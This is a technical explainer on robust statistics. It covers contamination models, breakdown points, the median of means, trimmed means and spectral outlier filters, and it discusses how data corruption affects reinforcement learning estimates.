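# Filtering outliers from learning data, and what happens to the filters in corrupted reinforcement learning

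## What corrupted data does to an estimate, and the terms needed to discuss it

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Data can be wrong by accident, as when a sensor breaks or a clerk misplaces a decimal point, or because someone planted false data to spoil a machine-learning model, which is called *data poisoning*. One defence is a *filter*, which deletes or down-weights suspect samples before estimation or training. Mathematicians have proved limits on the damage that gets past certain filters when the samples do not influence one another. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own decisions, so its samples depend on what it did earlier, and the proofs need further work.

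### One bad value

A single corrupted value can ruin the sample mean, the most familiar estimate. If one of 100 readings near 10 is changed to a million, the mean jumps from about 10 to about 10,010. In general, replacing a value x among n values with y shifts the mean by (y − x)/n, which is unbounded because y can be any number. The same change moves the median, the middle value of the sorted readings, no further than a neighbouring reading. An adversary has to control half of the data to push the median beyond all the genuine readings.

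The sample mean works well on clean data. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, considers n samples with d coordinates each and a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The sample mean's error is then of order √(d/n), and no other estimator improves on that by more than a constant factor.

### What the adversary sees and may change

Most of the theory starts with *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) samples, meaning that every sample comes from the same distribution and none affects another. An adversary then corrupts some of them. The *contamination fraction*, ε, is the share of individual samples that the adversary may corrupt. A *clean sample* comes from the distribution to be learned, however extreme its value. An *outlier* is a sample that the adversary put there, whether or not it looks unusual.

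Under *Huber contamination*, each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution Q that an adversary chooses, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The adversary must choose Q before seeing any data and cannot select clean samples to delete.

*Strong contamination* lifts both restrictions. The adversary inspects the whole clean dataset, then replaces up to εn of the n samples with arbitrary points. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also describes an adversary of intermediate power. Like Huber's adversary, it chooses the corruption without seeing the samples, but it can remove probability mass from the clean distribution as well as add to it.

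A strong adversary's ability to delete data matters a good deal. In a dataset of people's heights, it can replace the tallest 5% with invented people of average height. None of the invented people looks odd, and even a filter that found all of them would leave a dataset with too few tall people and a mean that is too low. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, identify this as the difficulty with such an adversary, because even the samples that came from the clean distribution can be biased.

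Collecting more data does not remove all the error that contamination causes. Suppose two normal (Gaussian) distributions have the same spread and means about ε apart. They overlap so much that an adversary can contaminate each one differently and make the two mixtures identical. Nobody can then tell from the mixture which mean is the true one, so an error of order ε remains however large n grows. Diakonikolas and Kane give this argument for Huber's adversary, and it also applies to the strong adversary, which is more powerful. In one dimension, the median matches this limit. Kamath gives its error as order 1/√n + ε for normal data under strong contamination, as long as ε is below a third.

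Estimating a mean from corrupted data requires some assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane construct a distribution in which exactly one value, the mean, has positive probability, equal to ε. With clean data, the mean is the first value to appear twice. An adversary who can corrupt an ε share of the data can delete the repeats, leaving no way to identify the mean.

Analysts seldom know ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this has essentially no effect on the accuracy of the estimate but greatly widens the margin of error the analyst has to state. The paper studies confidence sets, regions that contain the true mean with a stated probability, for normal data under Huber contamination. With ε known, the best region has a diameter of order √(d/n) + ε. With ε unknown, the order is 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε),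 which shrinks extremely slowly. The region has to stay valid in case there are outliers, so it is wider than it would be with ε known even when the data are perfectly clean.

### The breakdown point

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the largest share of the samples that an adversary can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays within some finite bound. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) derive it for the common cases. The mean has breakdown point 0. The j-th smallest of n values has breakdown point min(j − 1, n − j)/n. This is largest for the median, which withstands 50 bad samples out of 101. Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the smallest share that lets the adversary move the estimate beyond any bound, which is one sample more.

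If adding a constant to every sample adds the same constant to a location estimate, that estimate cannot stay bounded when an adversary may replace any half of the samples. Suppose that, for some dataset, it did stay between −M and M whichever half the adversary replaced. For the same dataset shifted up by 3M, the estimate would stay between 2M and 4M. But a dataset made of half the original values and half the shifted ones is a half-corrupted version of both, and its estimate cannot lie in both ranges.

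The breakdown point is a crude measure because it records only whether the error stays finite. Peter Huber, after whom the contamination model is named, thought people had come to overrate the breakdown point. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002), he wrote that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%.

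### From Tukey's warning to the algorithms of 2016

Stigler (2010) reports wide agreement that Huber and the statistician John Tukey were mainly responsible for creating the field. Huber traces its central insight to a 1960 paper by Tukey, which used a numerical example to show how badly tiny departures from their assumptions can affect some standard procedures. Tukey reasoned that analysts will notice gross departures, so they should worry about the ones they can barely detect. Huber introduced his contamination model in 1964. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in work from 1968 and 1971, and Davies and Gather (2005) trace the finite-sample version to work by David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

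By then Tukey had also found a good way to extend the median to many dimensions. His 1975 proposal defines the *depth* of a point as the smallest share of the data on either side of any flat cut through it. The *Tukey median* is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. Kamath reports that for normal data under strong contamination, its error is of order √(d/n) + ε, so the part due to the adversary, ε, does not grow with the number of dimensions.

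Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in general, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related procedure that takes one-dimensional medians along a grid of directions and combines them, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. If it grew as 2^d, 50 dimensions would require about 10^15 directions.

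The fast alternatives were inaccurate. One is to take the median of each coordinate separately, but an adversary can shift each coordinate of the estimate by about ε, which moves the whole estimate a distance of about ε√d in d dimensions. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 coordinates, that is about five times the standard deviation of a single coordinate, ignoring constants. The error can be this large despite the coordinate-wise median's high breakdown point, which only guarantees that the error stays finite until half the data are bad, in any number of dimensions. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples, can also be off by about ε√d.

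Throwing out apparent outliers and averaging the rest looked no better. In *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, Donoho and Gasko (1992) found that various estimators of this type have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, which is under 2% when d = 50. The Tukey median's breakdown point can reach 1/3 when the data are symmetric.

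For decades, statisticians had to choose between methods whose running time grew exponentially with the dimension d and methods whose error grew with it. Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that hardly any of the recently proposed methods could handle a regression on a 2,000 by 50 table. Two groups found ways around this tradeoff in 2016. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm whose error doesn't depend on d, and Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently found one whose error depends on d only mildly. One of the two methods in the Diakonikolas paper was a filter.

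### Remove, then estimate

A filter removes the suspect samples, then computes the ordinary estimate from what remains. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) observed that people had treated rejection rules as something like significance tests for a century, and proposed treating them as insurance policies instead. The comparison is useful because a rule discards genuine samples even when the data are clean, just as a policyholder pays premiums even when nothing goes wrong. According to the course notes *Robust estimators*, a rule that rejects everything more than three standard deviations from the mean discards about one sample in 371 from a normal population. A stricter threshold discards more. The discarded samples are all extreme, so if the clean distribution is skewed, losing them also biases the average.

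The three-sigma rule may also miss outliers because, as the notes point out, they distort the mean and standard deviation it relies on. Suppose the clean samples lie near zero and a fifth of the data lies at a single distant value M. The mean is then about 0.2M and the standard deviation about 0.4M. Every outlier is therefore about two standard deviations from the mean, however large M is, and the rule keeps them all. A rule that used the median as the centre and the median distance from it as the spread would catch them.

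In many dimensions, even that repair is not enough. A clean sample from a d-dimensional normal distribution typically lies about √d from the mean, because d small deviations add up. An adversary can therefore place outliers at distance √d, no further out than typical clean samples. These outliers move the mean by ε√d if they all lie in the same direction, and may be impossible to tell from clean samples if they lie in random directions.

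Diakonikolas and Kane resolve this by requiring the filter to catch only the "consequential outliers", those that move the estimate. Outliers in random directions mostly cancel. With 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, 5% of them outliers at distance 100, the outliers shift the mean by 5 if they share a direction but by only about 0.2 if their directions are random. Ordinary sampling error is already about 1, so the scattered outliers can stay. The filter may also remove some clean samples. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, no filter can be expected to remove only outliers, but a good one can ensure that it removes more outliers than clean samples.

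### When the samples come from decisions

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that tries out a series of new features on a random set of users and averages their ratings. Competitors may have registered some of the accounts, but the same users rate one feature after another, so the company can learn which accounts to distrust. In the paper's model, however, the company's conclusions don't affect later ratings. The problem is harder for a recommender that learns from user sessions, because what it shows a user affects what the user does next.

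The usual model for such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). For example, a site might make two recommendations per visit, each either a headline or a long essay. The *state* is whatever matters for the next choice, here whether the user is skimming or absorbed and whether the first or second recommendation comes next. The *action* is the choice of headline or essay, and the *reward* is the number of minutes the user then spends reading. The process is "Markov" because the chances of each reward and each next state depend only on the present state and action. An *episode* is one visit, and a *policy* is the rule the recommender uses to pick an action in each state.

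Say that every user arrives skimming. A headline earns one minute from a skimming user, who goes on skimming. An essay earns half a minute on average, but it absorbs one skimming user in ten, and an absorbed user will spend 20 minutes on a second essay. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under a given policy. The *Q-function* gives the expected total for taking a particular action first and following the policy after that. Take the policy that ends each visit in the best way, with an essay for absorbed users and a headline for the rest:

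- Q for opening with a headline is 1 + 1 = 2 minutes.
- Q for opening with an essay is 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.4 minutes.

The best policy therefore opens with the essay and gives the starting state a value of 3.4. *Regret* is the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. A recommender that opens its first 1,000 visits with a headline, and otherwise follows the best policy, has an expected regret of 1,400 minutes.

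A filter might discard the tenth of essay-first visits with the longest reading times, on the suspicion that bots produced them. If there were no bots, the filter has removed the visits in which the user became absorbed, which were the only samples of that rare state. The estimate for the essay drops to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 minutes, which reverses the ranking of the two actions, and the recommender chooses headlines.

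In *online* reinforcement learning, the recommender runs its current policy, observes the result and adjusts. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed log of visits that an earlier policy produced, and it cannot try anything new. (Kane and colleagues use these terms differently, for whether an estimate is due after every round or only at the end.) If the earlier policy almost never opened with an essay, a handful of fake visits can outnumber the genuine essay-first visits in the log, even when ε is tiny for the log as a whole. An online recommender can collect more visits, but early fake ones may steer it away from essays, so that the genuine visits that would have corrected the mistake never happen.

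## Filtering single numbers

The simplest filters work on independent samples that are each a single number, such as the minutes each user spends reading. Suppose the clean distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an adversary can corrupt up to a share ε of the n samples. Bounds on an estimate's error usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability.

### The median and the median of means

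The median tolerates almost 50% bad data, but it can be a poor estimate of the mean. If nine users in ten leave immediately and the tenth reads for 20 minutes, the mean is 2 minutes and the median is 0. Collecting more data doesn't remove this difference. For data with finite variance, *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) bounds the median's error by 2σ/(1/2 − ε), which is 4σ even without contamination.

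The *median of means* reduces this problem by dividing the samples at random into k blocks of m = n/k samples, averaging each block and returning the median of the k averages. Averages of many samples are distributed more symmetrically than the samples, so their median lies closer to μ.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that this works on clean data. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a variable with a given variance falls far from its mean, so each block average lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the block averages are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). With k = 8 log(1/δ) blocks, the error is therefore at most σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

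If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, the best guaranteed error bound for the ordinary mean is about σ/√(nδ), where n is the number of samples and δ is the failure probability. For 10,000 samples and a failure probability of one in a million, the bound is 10σ, compared with 0.21σ for the median of means. Rare but genuine extreme values cause the difference, so a robust estimator can be worth using even when nobody has tampered with the data.

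With contamination, each outlier can spoil a whole block, so the number of blocks has to exceed 2εn to keep most of them clean wherever the outliers fall. If ε = 0.04, a block can hold at most 12 samples, and its average stays noisy however large n is. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that the error due to contamination is then of order σ√ε for any ε up to 0.4.

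If the clean data have few extreme values, smaller blocks reduce this error, but only up to a point. Outliers can affect up to a fraction εm of the blocks, which shifts the median of the block averages by roughly σε√m. With skewed data, that median also differs from μ by roughly σ/m, which grows as the blocks get smaller. The two errors balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), giving a total error of order σε^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no block size improves on this order for all distributions whose tails shrink exponentially.

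### The trimmed mean

The *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If 18 of 20 readings are 10 and an adversary plants two readings of 100, the ordinary mean is (18 × 10 + 2 × 100)/20 = 19. Trimming a tenth of the readings from each end removes both 100s and two of the 10s, and the remaining 16 readings average 10.

An adversary can get outliers past this filter by making them less extreme, but that also limits the harm they do. Suppose an outlier survives when the filter removes the εn largest values. At most εn − 1 of the removed values can be outliers, so at least one is a clean sample, and it is at least as large as the surviving outlier. The same holds at the lower end. Every surviving outlier therefore lies within the range of the clean data, and trimming more than εn values from each end confines them to a narrower range.

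The trimmed mean is the ordinary mean when nothing is trimmed and the median when all but the middle is trimmed. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) traces the modern proposal to a 1962 paper by Tukey. It also reports that Stigler compared estimators on real datasets in 1977 and found that the mean with 10% trimmed from each end was often among the best. A 1982 reanalysis only partly supported this finding.

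### Splitting, clipping and averaging

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, prove an error bound for a variant that pulls extreme values in to a cutoff instead of deleting them. It has five steps:

1. Split the n samples into halves A and B, with N = n/2 samples each.
2. Set the trimming share τ = 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N.
3. Sort half A and take as cutoffs the values a share τ in from each end.
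4. In half B, raise every value below the lower cutoff to that cutoff, and lower every value above the upper cutoff to that one.
5. Average half B.

With 20,000 samples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, τ is about 0.087, so the cutoffs lie about 872 places in from each end of the 10,000 values in half A.

The adversary may put all its outliers into half A, where they would make up a fraction 2ε of the samples. Because τ is at least 8ε, the upper cutoff still lies, with high probability, between the values that a clean sample exceeds with probability 2τ and τ/2. The lower cutoff satisfies the corresponding bounds in the lower tail. By Chebyshev's inequality, both cutoffs are then within O(σ/√τ) of μ.

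The error in the final average has several sources. Clipping the tails of the clean distribution shifts its mean by at most order σ√τ. Random variation in half B adds an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n). The outliers make up at most a share 2ε of half B, and each can change a clipped value by no more than the distance between the cutoffs. Their total effect is of order εσ/√τ, which is at most of order σ√ε because τ is at least 8ε. Altogether, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is of order

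σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

Without the split, the same samples would set the cutoffs and go into the average, so each clipped value would depend on all the other samples. Standard bounds on the random variation of averages of independent quantities would then not apply directly. In their proof, Lugosi and Mendelson use the clean version of half A to find limits on where the cutoffs can fall, whatever the adversary does. The clean samples in half B are independent of those limits, and clipping makes them bounded, so the standard bounds apply.

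The split loses information because each step uses only half of the data. *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (2025), which studies a related clipped mean, calls the split an arbitrary choice that simplifies the proof, and uses all the data in both steps. Oliveira and colleagues prove that the classical trimmed mean also achieves the best possible order of error without a split. Their version removes about εn + log(4/δ) values from each end. In the example above, that is 206 of the 20,000 samples from each end, or 1% instead of 8.7%. Their proof fixes the values at which trimming stops on each side, so that the clean samples between those values behave like independent draws from the clean distribution restricted to that interval.

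### Data in a known range

If the clean data lie in a known range, the analyst can use the ends of the range as cutoffs. For ratings from 1 to 5, clipping everything to that interval means that each outlier changes one value by at most 4, so 1% of outliers can move the average by at most 0.04. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, who use trimmed means inside an algorithm that learns a Q-function, prove an error of order

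range × (ε + √(log(1/δ)/n))

under Huber contamination. This estimator doesn't need ε or δ as an input, only the range.

A trimmed mean can match this bound's dependence on ε without taking the range as an input. Oliveira and colleagues bound the error due to contamination by a term of order ν_p ε^(1 − 1/p), using whichever p ≥ 1 makes it smallest. Here ν_p is the p-th root of the average of |X − μ|^p over the clean distribution. Setting p = 2 gives σ√ε. If the data have a finite range, ν_p never exceeds it, so letting p grow gives at most range × ε with the same trimming rule.

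### Why no estimator beats √ε

Under bounded variance alone, the order σ√ε is the best that any estimator can achieve. To see why, take ε = 0.04 and consider two situations:

- The clean distribution is 5 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, and the adversary does nothing. The mean is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 and the variance is 0.04 × 25 − 0.2² = 0.96.
- The clean distribution is always 0, and a Huber adversary replaces each sample with a 5 with probability 0.04. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.

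The observed data have the same distribution in both situations, so no estimator can distinguish them. Discarding the 5s gives an error of 0.2 if they are genuine, and keeping them gives the same error if they are fake. The true means in the two situations differ by 0.2, so any estimate is at least 0.1 away from one of them. Any estimator therefore errs by at least 0.1 with probability at least one half in at least one of the two situations, however many samples it gets.

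The argument works for any ε. If the rare value is σ/√ε and has probability ε, the variance is at most σ² and the mean is σ√ε, which forces an error of at least σ√ε/2. A strong adversary may replace at most εn samples, but the number of rare values varies by chance and can exceed that limit. Lugosi and Mendelson allow for this by having the adversary hide a tail of probability ε/2, which changes only the constant.

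The same example shows that range × ε cannot be improved either. The range is 5, so range × ε is 0.2, twice the forced error. The standard deviation is about 0.98, so σ√ε is also about 0.2.

Stronger assumptions about the tails rule out such examples and allow smaller errors. A *sub-Gaussian* distribution has tails that shrink at least as fast as a normal distribution's. The table gives the order of the error that remains with unlimited data, as de Juan and Mazuelas report it, in units of σ. The numbers in brackets are for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

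| Clean data | Median of means | Trimmed mean | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite variance | √ε (0.1) | √ε (0.1) | √ε (0.1) |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε^(2/3) (0.046) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) |
| Normal | ε (0.01) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.021) | ε (0.01) |

The median of means needs a different block size for each row to get the smaller errors. The trimmed mean needs no such adjustment, which helps an analyst who doesn't know how heavy the tails are.

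### What the analyst has to know beforehand

Both the median of means and the trimmed mean need a value of δ to set the number of blocks or the amount of trimming. Lugosi and Mendelson's survey includes a proof that, under finite variance alone, no single estimator can achieve an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) at every confidence level. A single estimator can do so over a wide range of levels if the analyst assumes somewhat lighter tails.

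The analyst needs only an upper bound on ε, but guessing too low is dangerous. If the analyst trims only one reading from each end in the example of 20 readings, one of the 100s survives and the average is 15. If the planted readings were a million each, the average would be over 55,000.

Guessing too high a value for ε makes the trimmed mean less accurate. Its bound then holds with the guess in place of the true ε, so a guess of four times the true value doubles the contamination term σ√ε. In the example where one user in ten reads for 20 minutes, if there are no outliers, deleting 5% from each end lowers the average from 2 minutes to 1.1, and deleting 10% lowers it to 0. The Lugosi–Mendelson formula also stops working if the guess reaches 1/16, because τ then exceeds one half and the lower cutoff ends up above the upper one.

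If the range is too narrow, it clips clean data and biases the estimate, and more samples do not remove that bias. Too wide a range lets outliers shift the estimate further.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a way to estimate μ without knowing ε. The analyst runs the estimator with a decreasing series of guesses for ε and puts an interval around each estimate, extending on each side by the error bound for that guess. Every guess at or above the true ε gives an interval that contains μ, so these intervals all have a point in common. The analyst stops when the next interval would leave no common point, and returns a point shared by the intervals so far. That point also lies in the interval for the smallest guess at or above the true ε, so its distance from μ is at most twice that guess's error bound. For normal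 data in many dimensions, *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) uses a similar search that increases the error bound by a factor of 3.

The intervals depend on σ, however, and an analyst who knows neither σ nor ε cannot get an error of order σ√ε. Jain and colleagues prove this with a pair of distributions like the one above. If the data are a constant 0 with 4% contamination, then σ = 0, and the estimator would have to return almost exactly 0. If the 5s are genuine, then ε = 0, and with enough data the estimator would have to return almost exactly 0.2. No estimator can do both, because the data look the same in both cases.

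If σ is known, we can filter without knowing ε. Jain and colleagues describe a rule that removes the sample furthest from the mean, recomputes the mean, and repeats until the variance of the remaining samples is of order σ². Suppose σ is 1 in the example of 20 readings. The variance starts at 729, falls to about 404 when the rule removes one of the 100s, and falls to 0 when it removes the other.

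## Filtering vectors: the spectral filter

Trimming protects an average of single numbers because an outlier has to be extreme to do much harm. A sample with hundreds of coordinates can do harm without being extreme in any of them. Suppose the clean samples follow a standard normal distribution in 400 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and an adversary puts 5% of the data at the single point (1, 1, …, 1). Two obvious defences fail:

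- *Working coordinate by coordinate.* In each coordinate the outliers have the value 1, only one standard deviation from the mean, so trimming doesn't single them out. They shift each coordinate's median by just 0.066, but 400 such shifts combine to 0.066 × √400, or about 1.3.
- *Removing distant samples.* The outliers lie exactly 20 from the mean, which is √400, the typical distance of a clean sample.

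The ordinary mean moves by 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, so the coordinate-wise median does worse here than no defence. For comparison, the sampling error with 10,000 clean samples would be about 0.2.

However, the outliers are obvious along the diagonal from the origin through (1, 1, …, 1), where they all lie at 20 while the clean samples have a standard deviation of 1. The *spectral filter* finds such directions by looking for unusually large variance.

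### Moving the mean raises the variance

If outliers make up a share ε of the data and move the mean by a distance s, they must lie s/ε from the clean mean on average. They therefore add at least (1 − ε)s²/ε to the variance in the direction of the shift. With ε = 0.05 and s = 1, this is 19. The clean samples contribute another 0.95, for a total of 19.95, compared with 1 for clean data. To keep the variance low, an adversary must accept a smaller shift. Diakonikolas and colleagues built their 2016 filter on this observation.

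The *covariance matrix* Σ gives the variance in every direction. Along a vector v of length 1, the variance is vᵀΣv. The direction of largest variance is the matrix's *top eigenvector*, and the variance along it is the *top eigenvalue*. Computers can find both quickly without checking every direction.

### Stability and the covariance lemma

An adversary can also delete clean samples, so the method needs clean data that withstand deletion. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define this property, *stability*, for data on a scale where the clean variance is about 1. A set of points is (ε, r)-stable around the true mean μ if two conditions hold after any deletion or down-weighting that removes at most a share ε of the total weight:

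- The mean of what remains lies within r of μ.
- In every direction v, the average of (v·(x − μ))² over what remains lies within r²/ε of 1. Here v·(x − μ) is the position of sample x along v, measured from μ.

The smallest possible r depends on the tails of the clean distribution. For a standard normal distribution with ε = 0.05, deleting the highest 5% of values in one direction moves the mean by 0.109. Deleting the outermost 5%, half from each end, lowers the average square from 1 to 0.76. Both changes are within the limits for r = 0.11. This value does not depend on the number of dimensions, because each condition concerns one direction at a time.

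For sub-Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, r is of order ε√log(1/ε). If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, r is of order √ε. These values are for the distribution itself. In the sub-Gaussian case, a finite sample needs roughly d/ε² points to be equally stable. With bounded variance, roughly d/ε points are enough, but a few clean samples may be so extreme that they make the whole set unstable. In the proofs, those few are counted as outliers, and the stable set that remains is used.

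When the clean data are stable, the *covariance lemma* lets an analyst check the mean of the current data by measuring their variance. Suppose the clean data are (ε, r)-stable around μ, and the current data differ from them by at most a fraction ε. If the current data have variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, their mean lies within O(r + √(ελ)) of μ.

To prove it, split the current data into the surviving clean samples, a share 1 − ε with mean μ_G, and the outliers, a share ε with mean μ_B. Let D be the distance between the two means. In the direction from one to the other, the variance of the current data is at least

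(1 − ε) × (variance of the surviving clean samples) + ε(1 − ε)D².

By stability, the surviving clean samples have variance at least 1 − r²/ε − r². The last term appears because variance measures distances from μ_G, which may be up to r away from μ. The whole expression is at most 1 + λ, and rearranging gives

(εD)² ≤ (ελ + ε² + r²)/(1 − ε).

The current mean is μ_G + ε(μ_B − μ_G), so it lies within r + εD of μ. Since r is at least ε by definition, this bound is O(r + √(ελ)).

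With ε = 0.05 and r = 0.11, the mean is guaranteed to be within about 0.31 of the truth if the largest variance is 1.5, and within about 0.23 if it is 1. To use this guarantee, the analyst needs to know how large the clean variance should be, but not which samples are outliers.

### The algorithm

The spectral filter repeats the test and removes samples until the data pass:

1. Discard any samples that are obviously too far from the rest, such as those at many times the distance √d.
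2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining samples.
3. Find the top eigenvector v and the variance along it.
4. If that variance is no larger than a stopping threshold, return the mean.
5. Otherwise, give each sample x the score (v·(x − mean))², its squared distance from the current mean along v.
6. Remove the samples whose scores exceed a removal threshold, and return to step 2.

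In the example, v is the diagonal and the current mean is at 1 along it. Each outlier is 19 away from this mean and scores 361. A clean sample scores 2 on average, because the clean samples have variance 1 along v and the displacement of the mean adds another 1. The outliers are 5% of the data but contribute 0.05 × 361 = 18.05 to the average score, about nine tenths of the total. The clean samples contribute 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

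*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath et al., 2018) uses different removal thresholds for different kinds of clean data. If the clean distribution is sub-Gaussian, the filter looks for a distance beyond which there are far more samples than the clean tails allow. In the example, 5% of the samples lie more than 10 from the mean along v, where a normal distribution would put practically none. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar et al., 2019) compares this to testing, for each sample, the hypothesis that it is clean. The filter rejects the samples beyond a distance only when there are several times more of them than clean data would produce, so most of the samples it rejects are outliers.

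This rule doesn't work if the analyst knows only a bound on the variance, because genuine samples may lie far out too. In that case, the filter draws its threshold at random.

### Why random removal favours the clean samples

Let a_max be the largest distance of any sample from the current mean along v. The filter draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z, so Z is at most t with probability t². It then removes every sample whose distance is at least Z × a_max. It therefore removes a sample at distance a with probability (a/a_max)², which is the sample's score divided by the largest score.

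The expected number of samples removed from any group is therefore proportional to the group's total score. If the example has 10,000 samples, 500 of them outliers, the largest score is 361. The filter removes all 500 outliers and an expected 9,500 × 2/361, or about 53, clean samples.

The general argument compares the average score of the whole dataset with that of the clean samples. The average over the whole dataset is the variance along v, written λ*. The average over the clean samples is their variance along v plus the squared distance along v between their mean and the current mean. By the covariance lemma, that squared distance is at most of order ελ* when λ* is large. If the true variance is at most 1 in every direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues stop the filter once λ* is 9 or less. They prove that when λ* is above 9 and ε is small enough, the total score of all samples is at least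 four times the total score of the clean ones, so the filter removes at least three outliers for every clean sample it removes, in expectation.

A single round can still remove many clean samples. In the example, Z × a_max falls below 2 with probability (2/19)², or about 1%, and the filter then discards at least 16% of the clean samples. To limit such losses, the proof tracks the number of outliers left plus twice the number of clean samples lost. No round increases this sum on average, so the adversary and the filter together delete more than a fraction 9ε of the clean samples with probability at most 1/6. The process must end because every round removes at least the most distant sample.

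Down-weighting samples avoids the randomness. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) gives every sample an initial weight of 1 and, in each round, multiplies it by 1 − score/(largest score), which is the probability that a random threshold would have kept the sample. The paper uses this method for data with fewer samples than dimensions, and computes the scores from a table of inner products between samples instead of the covariance matrix. In the 400-dimensional example, two outliers have an inner product of 400, while the inner product of two clean samples is typically about 20 in absolute value.

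The filter needs another adjustment when it has to detect a small excess, such as a variance of 1.3 where clean data would have 1. Clean samples then account for most of the total score, so removing samples in proportion to their scores would mostly remove clean ones. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) sets every score to zero except the largest 2ε share. Under stability, any small group of clean samples can contribute at most roughly r²/ε to the variance. If the excess is well above that, it must come mainly from outliers, and they dominate the scores that the filter keeps.

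### Error rates and the data they require

If the filter stops when the largest variance has fallen to about r²/ε above its clean value, the two terms in the covariance lemma are of the same order, and the error is O(r). Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain these results under strong contamination, up to logarithmic factors in the sample sizes. The numbers in the last column are for ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, ignoring constants.

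| Clean data | Samples | Error due to contamination | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | d/ε | σ√ε | 0.22 |

Neither error grows with d, and both are of the same order as the best possible errors for single numbers. For exactly normal data, the filter's error is larger than the Tukey median's by a factor of √log(1/ε), but the filter is fast to compute.

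The theorems behind the table guarantee success with probability 9/10. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves that the ordinary filter also comes close to the best possible error at high confidence levels. The analyst can match the order of that error exactly by first averaging the data in blocks, as in the median of means, and then filtering the block averages.

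Achieving the smaller error in the table requires knowing the clean covariance. If the clean variance in some direction could be either 1 or 1.5, a filter cannot treat a variance of 1.5 as a sign of outliers. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, report that filters achieve only an error of order √(ε × largest clean variance) when the covariance is unknown, even if the clean data have light tails.

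This may be a limit on all fast algorithms. Lower bounds for *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, suggest that no efficient algorithm of this kind does better with far fewer than d² samples. Methods based on "sum-of-squares" programs do better, but they need stronger assumptions about the clean data and a sample size that grows as a high power of d.

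For normal data with unknown covariance, the analyst can first estimate the covariance from about d²/ε² samples. The covariance is an average of products of pairs of coordinates, so Diakonikolas and colleagues apply the filter to those products. An outlier that distorts the average of the products also raises their variance, which depends on fourth powers of the data. The estimate's error is of order ε log(1/ε) relative to the true covariance. The analyst can then use the estimate to rescale the data and filter for the mean. In 400 dimensions with ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes 64 million samples, compared with 160,000 when the covariance is known.

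### Running time

Finding the top eigenvector takes little time. The program starts from a random vector and multiplies it by the covariance matrix about log d times. It can do each multiplication from the n samples in about nd steps, without computing the matrix.

The number of rounds can be a bigger problem. Suppose the adversary splits the 5% of outliers equally among ten perpendicular axes, at distance 20 on each. The variance along each axis is then about 2.9, so a filter that handles one direction at a time needs about ten rounds. With more elaborate arrangements, it may need a number of rounds proportional to d.

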